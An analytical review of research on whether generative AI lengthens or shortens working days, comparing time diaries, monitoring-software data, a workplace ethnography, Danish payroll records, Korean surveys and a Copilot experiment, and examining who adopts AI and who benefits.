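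The way Jiang and colleagues measure pay may be part of the problem. For salaried people, they divide weekly earnings by usual hours, so unpaid overtime lowers measured hourly pay. Their separate data on salaries avoid this and show a similar pattern. Within an occupation, moving up 50 places in AI exposure went with about $800 more a year. Divided by 1.15 extra hours a week, or about 60 a year, that is roughly $13 per extra hour, less than half the average hourly wage of $28 in the diaries. The salary and hours figures come from different groups of people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that workers received little for the additional time.

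The second proposed cause is closer monitoring, which raises effort in the principal-agent model. The pandemic moved many jobs out of the office in 2020, and employers bought software to supervise people at home. Jiang and colleagues had a GPT model rate how much AI could improve control over each occupation's work, then compared 65 kinds of job that can be done remotely before and after 2020. Weekly hours rose by 2.2 more for employees in jobs at the 75th percentile of this rating than for those at the 25th.

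The rating describes what AI could do, not whether employers had installed it. Travel agents and credit analysts scored highest, and dancers and dentists were among the lowest. The pandemic disrupted travel agents' work so severely that any effect of monitoring on their hours would be hard to isolate, and much else changed for office workers in 2020. More direct support comes from reviews on Glassdoor, where employees rate their employers. Reviewers in more exposed occupations complained more often about surveillance, but no more often about losing their jobs.

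Jiang and colleagues report no significant effect for self-employed people, who have no boss to watch them, and treat this as support for the monitoring explanation. But the estimate rests on only 644 diaries, so the true effect could be almost 20 hours in either direction. For the part of the score that concerns directing people's work, the estimate for the self-employed is larger than the one for employees. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether monitoring is the cause.

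### Bargaining power

The diary study also has some of the best evidence on how workers' alternatives to their job affect their hours. Jiang and colleagues checked whether the link between AI complementarity and hours was weaker where workers had more power over employers, or where firms had more power over their customers and so more profit to share. The table gives the within-occupation change in weekly hours from the 25th to the 75th percentile of complementarity.

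| Measure | Change where workers or firms have less power | Change where they have more |
|---|---|---|
| Workers: many employers hire for the occupation in the state | +1.55 | +0.8 |
| Workers: many vacancies for each person employed | +2.05 | −0.85 |
| Firms: few rivals sell similar products | +1.25 | +0.65 |
| Firms: a few sellers dominate the industry | +1.4 | −0.15 |

Where employers struggled to fill vacancies, the increase in weekly hours disappeared. Hours may have fallen, but the drop of 0.85 hours is probably not distinguishable from zero. The difference between that group and everyone else is highly significant. The result fits the idea that workers with good alternatives take some of AI's gains as time off, or at least refuse to work longer.

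The evidence about dominant employers is weaker. The difference of 0.75 hours is significant only at the 10% level, and it is not significant when Jiang and colleagues use general AI exposure instead of complementarity. Their concentration measure also covers only publicly listed companies, so it misses hospitals, universities and most small firms. Of the two results for firms' power over customers, only the one for concentrated industries is significant.

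The paper's wording makes these results easy to misread. Its abstract states that the working day grew most in "competitive labor and product markets". Most economists call a labour market competitive when many employers compete for workers, but the study found the smallest increase in those markets. Jiang and colleagues mean markets in which workers compete for jobs, and their earlier abstract adds that workers there "have limited bargaining power".

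Jiang and colleagues also argue that AI has not improved what workers could get elsewhere, citing job satisfaction as evidence. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI exposure was associated with a fall of 0.026 points in Glassdoor ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, and a similar fall in ratings for work-life balance. With 2.6 million reviews, such a small change can be statistically significant without meaning much to any one employee. The ratings also measure satisfaction with the jobs people have, not the jobs they could get. Their own data suggest that outside options improved, because the same increase in exposure was associated with 3.65% more people leaving for a larger firm or a more senior role, which they interpret as a sign of better outside opportunities.

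Companies whose workforces were more exposed to AI were more profitable. Jiang and colleagues estimate that each extra weekly hour of work was associated with a 0.26 percentage point higher return on assets, against an average of 5.4%. However, they predicted hours at these companies from AI exposure rather than observing them, so the estimate can't distinguish profits due to longer hours from profits that AI brought in some other way.

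### AI users' computers

According to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026), ActivTrak analysed 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between 1 April and 25 September 2026. The average workday span was 7.6 hours for people who did not use AI and between 8.4 and 9.1 hours for those who did. Wilkins's *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (2026) describes the longer figures as the active working time of heavy users, but Tech Times UK's fuller account gives them as the workday spans of AI users in general.

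If a span runs from the day's first activity to its last, a prompt sent at nine by someone who usually stops at six adds three hours to the span, even if it takes only a minute. The gap of up to 90 minutes could therefore reflect a little extra work spread over the evening.

ActivTrak's categories suggest that the gap partly reflects which workers adopt AI. Heavy users spent more than 45 minutes a day in AI tools over at least five sessions, regular users spent 10 to 45 minutes, and light users less than 10. If the range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours covers all these groups, even light users had days at least 48 minutes longer than non-users. A few minutes of AI a day could hardly have caused that difference. Managers and people with heavy workloads probably work longer and have more occasions to try the tools.

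The figures on after-hours work suggest that heavy users may not have had the longest days. They worked 18 minutes more outside scheduled hours than non-users, and this after-hours work made up 32.3% of their day, against 31.9% for non-users. If both percentages refer to the workday span, non-users worked about 2.4 hours outside their schedule and heavy users about 2.7, which implies a span of roughly 8.4 hours for heavy users. The 9.1-hour days would then belong to people who used AI less. The schedules in the software may also be inaccurate, because ordinary office workers seem unlikely to spend almost a third of every day outside their agreed hours.

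ActivTrak's other analyses differ on the size of the gap and sometimes on its direction. In its 2025 report on 218,900 employees at 777 companies, ActivTrak found that AI users' days were only 8 minutes longer than other people's. In mid-2026, ActivTrak's *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) analysed 120,620 users at 1,009 organisations. AI users had 17 more minutes of productive time a day than non-users, but the deepest users had a shorter daily span (6 hours 46 minutes) than the group below them, who used AI regularly for particular tasks (7 hours 5 minutes).

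Altemus claims too much, for the same reason as the October headline, when she concludes that deep use of AI "drives shorter workdays". The deepest users were only 2% of the workforce, and they may have been unusually organised or had unusual jobs. The 17-minute gap stayed almost constant for three quarters, which she takes as proof of a lasting gain, but it would also have stayed constant if the two groups had always differed and AI had changed nothing. A difference-in-differences comparison would need to follow the same people from before they started using the tools.

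ActivTrak's 2026 State of the Workplace report compared working time over time. It found that AI users spent more time on every category of work it measured, with increases of between 27% and 346%, including 104% for email and 145% for chat. Fortune (2026) quotes the report's conclusion: "The data is unambiguous: AI does not reduce workloads."

The increases are hard to reconcile with the length of a working day. If the categories covered most of an eight-hour day and each grew by at least 27%, the day would now last more than ten hours. Either the categories cover a small part of the day, or people moved work into the applications that the software tracks. The report also contains signs of lighter workloads. According to TechIntelPro, the share of overutilised employees fell by 42%, to 7%, while productive time on Saturdays rose by 46%, to 4 hours 37 minutes. People may be spreading the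 same work over more days, which an average for weekdays would not show.

ActivTrak has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells monitoring software and products for measuring how AI affects work, and the page with its October announcement invites readers to a planning session on where to invest in AI. It therefore gains more from persuading employers that they need to measure hours than from any particular answer about them, and both the alarming finding and the encouraging one help persuade them. An independent researcher with access to the data could follow each person before and after their first use of AI, which would remove much of the problem with comparing users and non-users.

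### More work without being asked

The Berkeley study better explains how saved time might turn into more work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of Berkeley's Haas School of Business, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed employees on site two days a week and interviewed about forty of them, including engineers, designers and product staff. The employees had broad access to generative AI. Ye told Laura Counts, in an interview for the university, that they had started without a hypothesis about whether AI would increase or reduce work.

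The researchers found that staff took on tasks that would once have belonged to a colleague, or that nobody would have attempted. Because a prompt takes seconds to write, staff also began to work at times when they used to pause, such as at lunch, in the minutes before a meeting, or in the evening when an idea occurred to them. They kept several pieces of work going at once. Some wrote code by hand while an AI tool produced an alternative version, or ran several AI agents in parallel. Willison (2026), a programmer who quotes the researchers' account, recognised the pattern from his own work and described the productivity boost as exhausting.

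Managers often had not asked for the extra work. People described excitement and momentum while using the tools, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye warns that extra effort can gradually become expected. Evening replies became expected in much the same way among professionals with mobile email.

This account differs from the theory that employers use their power over schedules to lengthen the day. The staff chose the extra tasks, at least at first, and seem to have enjoyed them. But the employer still had some influence over their choices. Where promotion or job security depends on output, people have a reason to show what they can do with a new tool, much as law firm associates work late to look committed. The study doesn't show how much of the extra work came from enthusiasm and how much from ambition or worry.

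Ranganathan and Ye describe the research as in progress, and their evidence is about work intensity more than hours. They did not compare the company with a similar one that lacked the tools, and many of the reported changes rely on people's memories of their work before AI. A young technology company is also unusual because its staff can usually find another feature to build, whereas a payroll clerk who finishes the month's salaries early has no more to process.

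The ethnography also can't easily explain the large effect in the time diaries. Someone who sends a prompt over lunch would probably record only lunch, so work like this during breaks would barely change the diary figure. To add 3.75 hours a week to the diaries, people would have to stay at work later or work in the evening for a substantial time. In ActivTrak's data, by contrast, a single prompt could lengthen the measured day if sent before the usual start or after the usual finish.

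As a remedy, Ranganathan and Ye propose an "AI practice", a set of shared habits about when and how to use the tools. Before a major decision, a team might pause to raise a counterargument or check how the choice fits the company's goals. People would deal with non-urgent AI results in batches instead of reacting to each one as it appears, and would protect blocks of time for concentrated work. Teams would also set aside time to talk, so that people don't spend the whole day alone with software.

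Nobody has yet shown that these habits shorten the working day. They address interruptions and speed, which seem to have made the work tiring, but they don't limit how many tasks a person takes on or determine who gets the time AI saves. Ye says the aim is not to slow innovation. A team that started protecting its lunch hour but kept its wider range of tasks might finish work later.

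## What is the evidence that it does not?

Two years after ChatGPT appeared, Danish workers who used AI chatbots had seen no change in their paid hours relative to similar workers who did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found this by linking a survey from late 2024 to the monthly records that employers send to the tax authorities. They invited 115,000 people, and about 25,000, from 7,000 workplaces, completed the survey. Each worked in one of 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to have the earliest and strongest effects, including accounting, law, marketing, software development, office clerical work and teaching.

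Only about 22% of the people invited completed the survey, which would bias the results if AI enthusiasts were more likely to respond. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore offered randomly varied prizes of 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes drew more responses, but the answers hardly differed across prize levels.

The study compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, of similar age, sex and experience, whose employers did not encourage chatbots. After November 2022, recorded hours, hourly wages and monthly earnings followed the same course in both groups. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Statistics Denmark's *Employees (monthly)* counts 160.33 paid hours a month, or 37 a week, as full-time, so 2% of a full-time job is about 44 minutes a week.

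Users earned 9% more than non-users if their employers encouraged chatbots and 4% more if not, but both gaps already existed before ChatGPT.

The average could still hide an effect on heavy users. About six in ten respondents had used a chatbot for work, but only one in six did so daily. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in earnings even for daily users, or for people who said they saved more than an hour on each day of use. That makes a large raise or promotion unlikely, but salaried workers can work longer days without earning more.

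Comparing users with non-users also can't detect a change that affects both, so Humlum and Vestergaard looked at whole workplaces and occupations. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed no differently from those at other workplaces, again to within 2%. The 11 occupations together accounted for a steady 20% of all paid hours in Denmark before and after chatbots arrived. They also cite a Finnish study of population data, in which hours in occupations exposed to generative AI did not diverge from hours in other occupations.

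### Paid hours and unpaid overtime

The Danish register can't show whether anyone's working day got longer because, like most payroll records, it leaves out unpaid overtime. Statistics Denmark defines a paid hour as one for which an employer has paid wages or which a salary covers.

Other Danish statistics come closer to the hours people actually work. Statistics Denmark's *Working time accounts* use earnings statistics to convert paid hours into hours worked, and it adds a supplement for unpaid overtime to the national accounts. Neither adjustment distinguishes chatbot users from anyone else, so these statistics can't show whether chatbot use changes working hours.

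The register does rule out some changes in hours. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their hours on average. If they had all moved to contracts 3% shorter, the records would show it, as they would a large rise in paid overtime. Incumbent staff at workplaces that encouraged chatbots had no significant change in recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations. These included customer support and clerical work, where employers are probably more likely to count hours and pay for extra ones. A shift of half an hour a week would be too small to detect, and unpaid evening work by salaried staff would not appear in the records, however much of it they did.

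National averages are an even cruder test. American workers as a whole saved 2.2% of their hours in the second quarter of 2026, or 52 minutes in a 40-hour week. Even if they had taken all of that time off, only 18 minutes of the reduction would have come after the end of 2024. A small change in the share of part-time workers or in demand for overtime could hide the reduction.

### How much time do people save?

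The quarterly American series by Bick and colleagues is the best guide to the trend because the question is the same in every round. Most of the rise from 1.4% to 2.2% of all work hours came during 2025, and the share hardly changed between the first and second quarters of 2026. The share grew much faster in business and financial occupations, from an estimated 1.5% in early 2025 to 3.2% a year later.

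In the same survey, workers used generative AI during 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog. Dividing the 2.2% saved by that figure suggests that an hour of work with AI saves about 21 minutes. That means the average user works with AI for roughly six hours a week and saves a little over two hours.

The Danish and Korean surveys give smaller savings per user, but they differ from the American one in whom and what they asked.

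| Survey | Users counted | Period | Time saved, as a share of users' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 11 exposed occupations | Anyone who had ever used a chatbot for work | Late 2024 | 3.0% |
| South Korea, all occupations | People who used generative AI for work in the previous week | Mid-2025 | 3.8% |
| United States, all occupations | People who used generative AI for work in the previous week | Second quarter of 2026 | About 5.5% |

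The Danish average covers a range from 0.7% among teachers to 5.6% among software developers and 6.1% among marketing professionals. It also includes people who had tried a chatbot only a few times.

These figures depend on how researchers turn rough answers into hours. Danish respondents chose between under 15 minutes, 15 to 60 minutes and over an hour saved per day of use, and Humlum and Vestergaard counted "over an hour" as 90 minutes. ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025) reports that 20.5% of weekly users in the American survey said in November 2024 that they had saved four hours or more. Counting these people as saving six hours instead of four would raise the average by about 25 minutes a week, or 1% of a 40-hour week, which is large compared with an average saving of about 5%.

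The bigger problem is that the American question relies on a hypothetical week without AI. Suppose an analyst uses a chatbot to write a background note that would have taken her three hours. If she would otherwise never have written it, she can truthfully report saving three hours, but she hasn't gained three hours that could shorten her week. In that case, the question counts extra output as time saved.

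People may also forget the time they spend writing prompts and correcting the results. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may overestimate the benefits of these tools, and cite experimental research, including a study of experienced software developers. They doubt that this fully explains why pay did not rise, because 97.7% of users themselves said that chatbots had made no difference to their earnings.

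### What people did with the time

Most Danish users said they used some of the time AI saved them for other work. Among those who reported saving time, 85% spent some of it on different tasks and 29% did more of the same tasks, while only 7% took more breaks and 6% had more leisure (respondents could give more than one answer). About a quarter of users reported no time savings, so the 85% amounts to about 64% of all users.

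AI also created some of that other work. Even where employers had taken no steps to promote chatbots, 8% of users had taken on new tasks because of them. Across all respondents, about 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or making sure AI use followed the rules, and another 26% involved building AI into existing work processes. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot for work, 10% had extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

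Suh and Oh's Korean survey points more towards workers taking the time AI saves as slack. Respondents stated their total weekly hours and the hours they spent working, excluding breaks and idle time. They then picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation, estimated how AI had changed the time each one took, and rated their current output of each against a level of 100 before AI. Recent AI users saved 3.8% of their working time, which comes to 1.4% across all workers.

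The time savings were uneven. About half of users reported little or none, and some said their work took longer. A single task accounted for about 70% of the typical user's savings. Problem-solving and data analysis took 11.8% less time with AI, while handling customer complaints was among the few tasks that took longer.

A closer test supported the near-zero correlation (0.008) between time saved and output. Someone who used all the saved time to do more of the same work should produce about 1% more for each 1% of time saved. After adjusting for occupation and personal characteristics, Suh and Oh estimate that increase at zero, with a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 0.3.

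This evidence is less conclusive than it looks. Random errors in people's estimates of the time they saved would pull the figure towards zero even if saved time did turn into output. The output question also covers only the tasks that respondents selected, so it would miss the reshuffling that most Danish users described. 36% of Korean users said they had produced less since they started using AI, and 40% of those said they weren't yet used to the tools. It is hard to believe that so many people would keep using a tool that reduced their output, so some may have misunderstood the question.

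Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as on-the-job leisure. Users' leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points of their time at work, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. But a 3.8% time saving is about an hour and a half, so the added leisure accounts for only a third of it. Unless respondents overestimated their savings, the other hour must have gone into other work or shorter hours. If it had all gone into shorter hours, the working week would have shrunk by about 2.4%, a more striking result than the one in the paper's abstract.

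The Korean and Danish answers are also hard to reconcile. At most 13% of the Danish users who saved time took any of it as breaks or leisure, or about 10% of all users. Each of them would need about five extra hours of leisure a week to raise the average across all users by half an hour. Workplaces in the two countries may differ, and Danish workers may have been reluctant to report taking more breaks or leisure. The Korean survey avoided asking about this directly by having people report their active and total hours separately. But it relied on memories of work before AI, so neither survey clearly gives the better estimate of slack.

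### What computer records show

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. It used computer logs, which do not depend on anyone's memory. About half of the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to the programs people use for email, documents and meetings. Because the workers were assigned at random, a difference between the groups is unlikely to reflect the kind of person who chooses to use AI. ActivTrak's comparisons cannot rule this out, which is their main weakness.

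Workers with Copilot cut their weekly email time by 1.3 hours, from 11.7. That average includes people who rarely used the tool. For those who used it in at least half of the weeks, Dillon and her co-authors estimate a fall of 3.6 hours, or 31%.

The larger figure comes from scaling up the smaller one. Being in the group with Copilot raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points, and 1.3 divided by 0.36 is 3.6. This assumes that people who used the tool less often saved no time. If they saved some, the true figure for regular users is lower.

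The way the logs measure time may also explain part of the fall. When someone opens several emails less than 15 minutes apart, the whole stretch counts as email time. Someone who used to check their inbox every ten minutes while writing a report, and now reads everything at nine o'clock, would appear to save hours even if they spent just as long reading. Copilot users did group their email into fewer sessions. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though random assignment gave them less room to influence the result than comparing users with non-users would have.

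Time spent in video meetings and the number of documents completed did not clearly change. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email by themselves, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. Typically only about one in eight of a participant's close colleagues had the tool. The effects were no different for people with more colleagues who had it, although most people on those teams still lacked it.

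The experiment did not measure total working hours. Regular users gained about four hours a week of what Dillon and colleagues call concentration time, stretches of at least half an hour during the workday without email. They might have spent it on difficult work, talking to colleagues or resting. The only direct evidence about the length of the day is that time spent on email outside normal hours fell from a starting point of 2.2 hours a week, by 18 minutes for everyone with access and about 50 minutes for regular users. People may have had freer evenings, or they may have spent the time on other kinds of work.

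AI can also free time outside paid work. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tracked web browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households that started using ChatGPT spent more time on leisure sites and no less on productive activities such as education and job search, counting the time in ChatGPT itself. They seemed to use ChatGPT mostly for productive activities, and Blank and colleagues infer that it helped people finish these faster, leaving more time for leisure.

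Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others, so the study relies on how useful the tool was likely to be to each household, based on the sites the household visited in 2021. The resulting estimate is that adoption raised leisure browsing by about 150 log points, more than quadrupling it.

That number is sensitive to small differences between households that have nothing to do with ChatGPT. A household with a usefulness score one standard deviation higher was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024, so an effect of 150 log points rests on such households increasing their leisure browsing by only about 4% more than others. Anything else that caused a 4% difference, such as children returning to classrooms after a year of lessons at home, would look like an equally large effect of ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues compare households of the same demographic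 type in the same region, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

The data also exclude phones and everything people do offline, so more leisure browsing on a computer might replace time watching television. The study has no information on paid work. Its results are compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that people in exposed jobs have less leisure, because someone can finish a tax return faster at home and still stay later at the office.

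### Which disagreements are real?

The evidence for longer days and the evidence against them come from different measures, countries and years.

| Study | How it identifies AI | What it measures | Years | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Exposure of the occupation | Time diaries, US | 2022–2023 | 3.75 more hours a week (95% interval 0.9 to 6.6) |
| ActivTrak | Use, from software records | Span of the workday on computers | 2026 | Users' days up to 90 minutes longer |
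| Berkeley ethnography | Access at one US company | Observation and interviews | 2025 | More tasks, fewer pauses |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Use, from a survey | Paid hours, Denmark | To the end of 2024 | No change, to within 2% |
| Suh and Oh | Use, from a survey | Recalled time by task, South Korea | 2025 | 3.8% less time on tasks, slightly more leisure at work |
| Dillon and colleagues | Random access | Email, meetings and documents | 2023–2024 | 1.3 fewer hours of email a week, total hours unknown |

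Distinguishing exposure to AI from use of it removes most of the conflict with ActivTrak's findings. The gap in its October comparison may reflect who adopts AI, much as Danish users already earned more before chatbots arrived. Korean AI users also tended to work slightly longer weeks than comparable non-users, but a single survey can't show whether the AI use or the longer hours came first.

The distinction does not explain the conflict with the diaries. Jiang and colleagues compared more and less exposed occupations, so their result could include pressure on people who never used AI. Comparing Danish users with non-users would miss that pressure, but Humlum and Vestergaard also followed whole occupations. The share of all Danish hours worked in their 11 exposed occupations stayed level at 20%. It would have risen to about 21.6% if paid hours in those occupations had grown by 10% relative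 to other jobs.

Unpaid work is a doubtful explanation for the difference between the diaries and the Danish register. It would require salaried staff in exposed jobs to have added almost four hours a week without any of it appearing as paid time. But in Jiang and colleagues' twenty-year data, the link between AI exposure and longer hours was at least as strong among people paid by the hour, whose extra time should appear on a payroll.

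The two results are closer than they look, though, because the diary estimate could be as low as 0.9 hours a week, which is 2.6% of the average week in that study and only slightly above the Danish limit. A modest increase, much of it unpaid, would fit both results. An increase of almost four hours would mean that American and Danish workplaces had reacted very differently to the same software.

That is possible, since collective agreements cover 81% of Danish workers, and Jiang and colleagues found no lengthening of hours where American employers struggled to fill vacancies. But the diary estimate is imprecise and implies implausibly large effects on each user, so it is more likely that the estimate is too high. The size of the effect is still disputed, and a larger American sample that linked hours to actual AI use would do the most to settle it.

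The Danish study and the Berkeley ethnography are compatible, because paid hours can stay the same while people do more work in each hour. Staff at the American company in the ethnography took on more tasks and filled their pauses with work, and most Danish users who saved time spent it on other tasks.

Those accounts are harder to reconcile with the Korean one, in which people gained some slack. The disagreement about work intensity seems real, though it may come from differences between workplaces, such as whether staff have fixed quotas.

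The drop in after-hours email can be consistent with the evening prompts that the Berkeley researchers described and the extra 18 minutes a day of after-hours work among ActivTrak's heavy users, because someone could spend less of the evening on email and more of it using a chatbot. None of the three studies measured both email and chatbot use in the same people before and after they started using AI.

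The diaries and the Danish register both cover 2023, so differences in timing can't explain why they disagree. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on users' earnings in 2023 or 2024, and the monthly records show no jump in hours in either year. An effect of several hours within a year of ChatGPT's release should have been visible, at least in paid overtime.

The Danish records and the email experiment both end in 2024, when most people used AI to answer questions and draft text. In 2025, staff at the company the Berkeley researchers studied were running several AI agents in parallel, and the share of American work hours saved by AI has grown by about half since the end of 2024. The absence of an effect on Danish hours by December 2024 is therefore not evidence for or against reports of longer days in 2026. Statistics Denmark still collects the same records every month, so Humlum and Vestergaard's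 comparison could be extended to the period when agents became common, although it would still leave out unpaid work.

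## Who has AI tools, and who gains from them?

Bick and colleagues estimate that 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 33% less than two years earlier. The rest had no time savings of their own from AI to turn into output, slack or a shorter week. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) gives lower estimates for weekly use, at 39% in the same survey and 28% in a two-year study by Gallup and two partners.

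AI use varies most visibly between occupations. The table gives some of the shares that Bick and colleagues found in four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026.

| Occupation | Share using generative AI at work |
|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87% |
| Chief executives | 80% |
| Software developers | 79% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% |
| Bank tellers | 18% |
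| Janitors and building cleaners | 14% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% |
| Animal caretakers | 5% |

Some of these estimates may rest on only a few dozen people, which may be why construction equipment operators appear to use AI as much as many office workers do (61%). The low figure for receptionists, whose predicted use was 54%, is more plausible because clerical workers in general use AI less than their exposure scores predict.

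AI use also varies widely within occupations, with occupation accounting for less than a fifth of the differences in who uses it. Bick and colleagues then compared people who do the same detailed task, such as preparing research reports. The task accounts for 11% of the variation in use, and adding age, sex, race and education raises that only to 13%. Accounting for which individual is doing the task raises it to 44%, because some people use AI for most of their tasks and others for almost none.

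Demographic gaps in AI use can be large even when demographics explain little of the variation between individuals. If 35% of one group and 45% of an equally large group use AI, the ten-point gap accounts for about 1% of that variation.

In the Korean survey from mid-2025, Suh and Oh found large gaps in AI use even after adjusting for education, income, occupation, industry and firm size. Workers in their twenties were 32 percentage points more likely to use AI than those in their fifties, workers in their thirties 23 points and those in their forties 14 points. Men were 7 points more likely to use it than women. Compared with people who had finished only high school, graduates of four-year colleges were 13 points more likely to use AI and people with doctorates 33 points. People with higher incomes also used AI more, but the link with income disappeared after adjusting for the other factors.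 Higher earners therefore seem to use AI more mainly because they have more education and do work that AI suits.

Gallup's *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that American AI users notice gains in speed and creativity but are more likely than others to already hold what Gallup calls quality jobs.

Early users may also pull further ahead, because learning to use AI for one task makes it easier to use for the next. Among current users, Bick and colleagues found that those who had used AI six months earlier applied it to about 0.4 more tasks, out of the 4.7 that the average worker does. Enthusiasts would show the same pattern without any learning, so the researchers also looked at how often other people used AI for each worker's remaining tasks. They estimated that using AI for 10 percentage points more of one's other tasks made a person 5 to 7 points more likely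 to use it for a given task. This assumes that people who like AI do not choose jobs full of tasks that suit it, which is hard to verify.

### What employers do

Employers also differ in how much they support chatbot use. In the Danish survey of late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard found that 43% of employers in the 11 exposed occupations encouraged chatbots, 21% allowed them without encouraging them and 6% banned them. Among those that encouraged them, 61% had a company chatbot, 39% offered training and 29% did both. About one in eight employers therefore encouraged chatbots, provided one and offered training. Firm age, size, productivity and other characteristics explained just 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation, so two accountants at similar firms could have had very different support.

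The table shows the share of workers who had ever used a chatbot for work, adjusted for occupation, age, sex and experience.

| Employer support | Had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Company chatbot only | 57% |
| Training only | 69% |
| Encouragement only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily AI use was 7% without support, 18% with encouragement alone and 28% with all three forms of support. Where employers provided all three, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

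Humlum and Vestergaard see signs that the three measures reinforce one another, but the figures for ever having used a chatbot don't show this clearly. The gaps for the three separate measures add up to 79 percentage points, while the gap for all three together is 52, partly because no share can exceed 100%. More surprisingly, the cheapest measure has the largest gap. Since chatbots cost little, many people may have been waiting to hear that using one at work was acceptable.

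These findings do not prove that encouragement or training caused the higher use. The policies were not randomly assigned, and Humlum and Vestergaard call the comparison descriptive. A firm may offer training because its staff already use chatbots, and keen users may be more likely to notice a policy or sign up for a course. The pattern holds after adjusting for firms' characteristics and workers' detailed tasks, and when the researchers rely on colleagues' answers about the employer's policy. Using colleagues' answers addresses the problem of keen users remembering policies better, but not the possibility that whole workplaces were keen from the start.

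The same caution applies to the evidence that employers can narrow the gender gap. An earlier draft of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports that women were 12 percentage points less likely than comparable men to have used chatbots where employers did not encourage it. The gap was 5 points where employers did encourage it, and 3.6 points with training. The age gap was also about 40% smaller with encouragement. But encouragement alone may have widened the gender gap in frequent use, which probably matters more for saving time than having tried a chatbot once. Banning chatbots cut use to about a third of its usual level but left roughly 80% of the gender gap.

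Employers may also explain part of the difference between countries. According to a discussion of the research for Brookings (2025), 43% of workers in the United States use generative AI, compared with an average of 32% in six European countries. Differences in workers, occupations, industries and firm size account for 55% of that gap, and employers' encouragement accounts for 80% of the rest, leaving about one of the 11 points unexplained. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, also links AI use to how firms manage their staff. These are associations too, and firms that encourage AI use may differ in other ways.

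If support does bring in new users, the average benefit per user may fall even though every user gains. Suppose that ten colleagues could each save a different number of hours a month with AI, from one to ten, and that using it takes six hours of effort a month. Only the four who would save more than six hours use it, and they save 8.5 hours on average. If training cuts the effort to two hours, eight people use AI, and the average saving falls to 6.5 hours. Danish users nevertheless reported benefits that were 10% to 40% greater when employers encouraged chatbots. Encouragement may make the tools more useful, for instance because managers change how teams work, or the firms that encourage AI may be those with the most to gain.

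### Novices and experts

Several experiments found that AI helps the least skilled people most. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks typical of jobs such as marketing and human resources, and let a random half use ChatGPT. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, those with ChatGPT spent about three minutes before pasting in a large block of text and another 14 editing it. They saved ten minutes, or 37%. The weaker writers gained most, which narrowed the gap between them and the stronger writers.

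Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The gain was about a third for novices and less skilled agents, but the best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant was trained on successful past conversations, so its suggestions probably passed on to newcomers what good agents already knew.

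The results were similar for 758 management consultants in a study led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua. With AI, consultants who had performed below average beforehand improved their scores by 43%, and the others by 17%. But on a task the researchers chose because the AI would get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer.

AI tools can also help stronger performers more than weaker ones. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on their phones. Owners who were already doing well improved their results by roughly 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. A novice support agent can send a suggested reply with little change, but a business owner has to choose which problem to ask about and which advice to follow. People who are good at running a business are probably better at both. Work with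 AI agents may be more like the Kenyan case because people have to direct and check them, though this is a guess.

AI can also slow experienced people down. Joel Becker and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group METR, had 16 experienced software developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The developers' misjudgment matters more here, because most figures on who saves time come from people's own estimates.

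With that caveat, the Korean answers support the idea that novices gain more. Among users in the same kind of job, those with 20 years less experience saved an extra 1.9 percentage points of their time, half the average saving of 3.8%. Age and sex made no clear difference to time saved. Women reported a change in output about 3 points better than men's, although fewer women used AI.

AI may help beginners catch up with others in the same job, but across jobs the gains seem to go to people who are already well placed. Gallup finds the most widespread productivity gains among leaders and knowledge workers, and Kemp reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, which take up more of an analyst's day than a cleaner's. AI could therefore narrow the gap between junior and senior lawyers while widening the gap between lawyers and receptionists.

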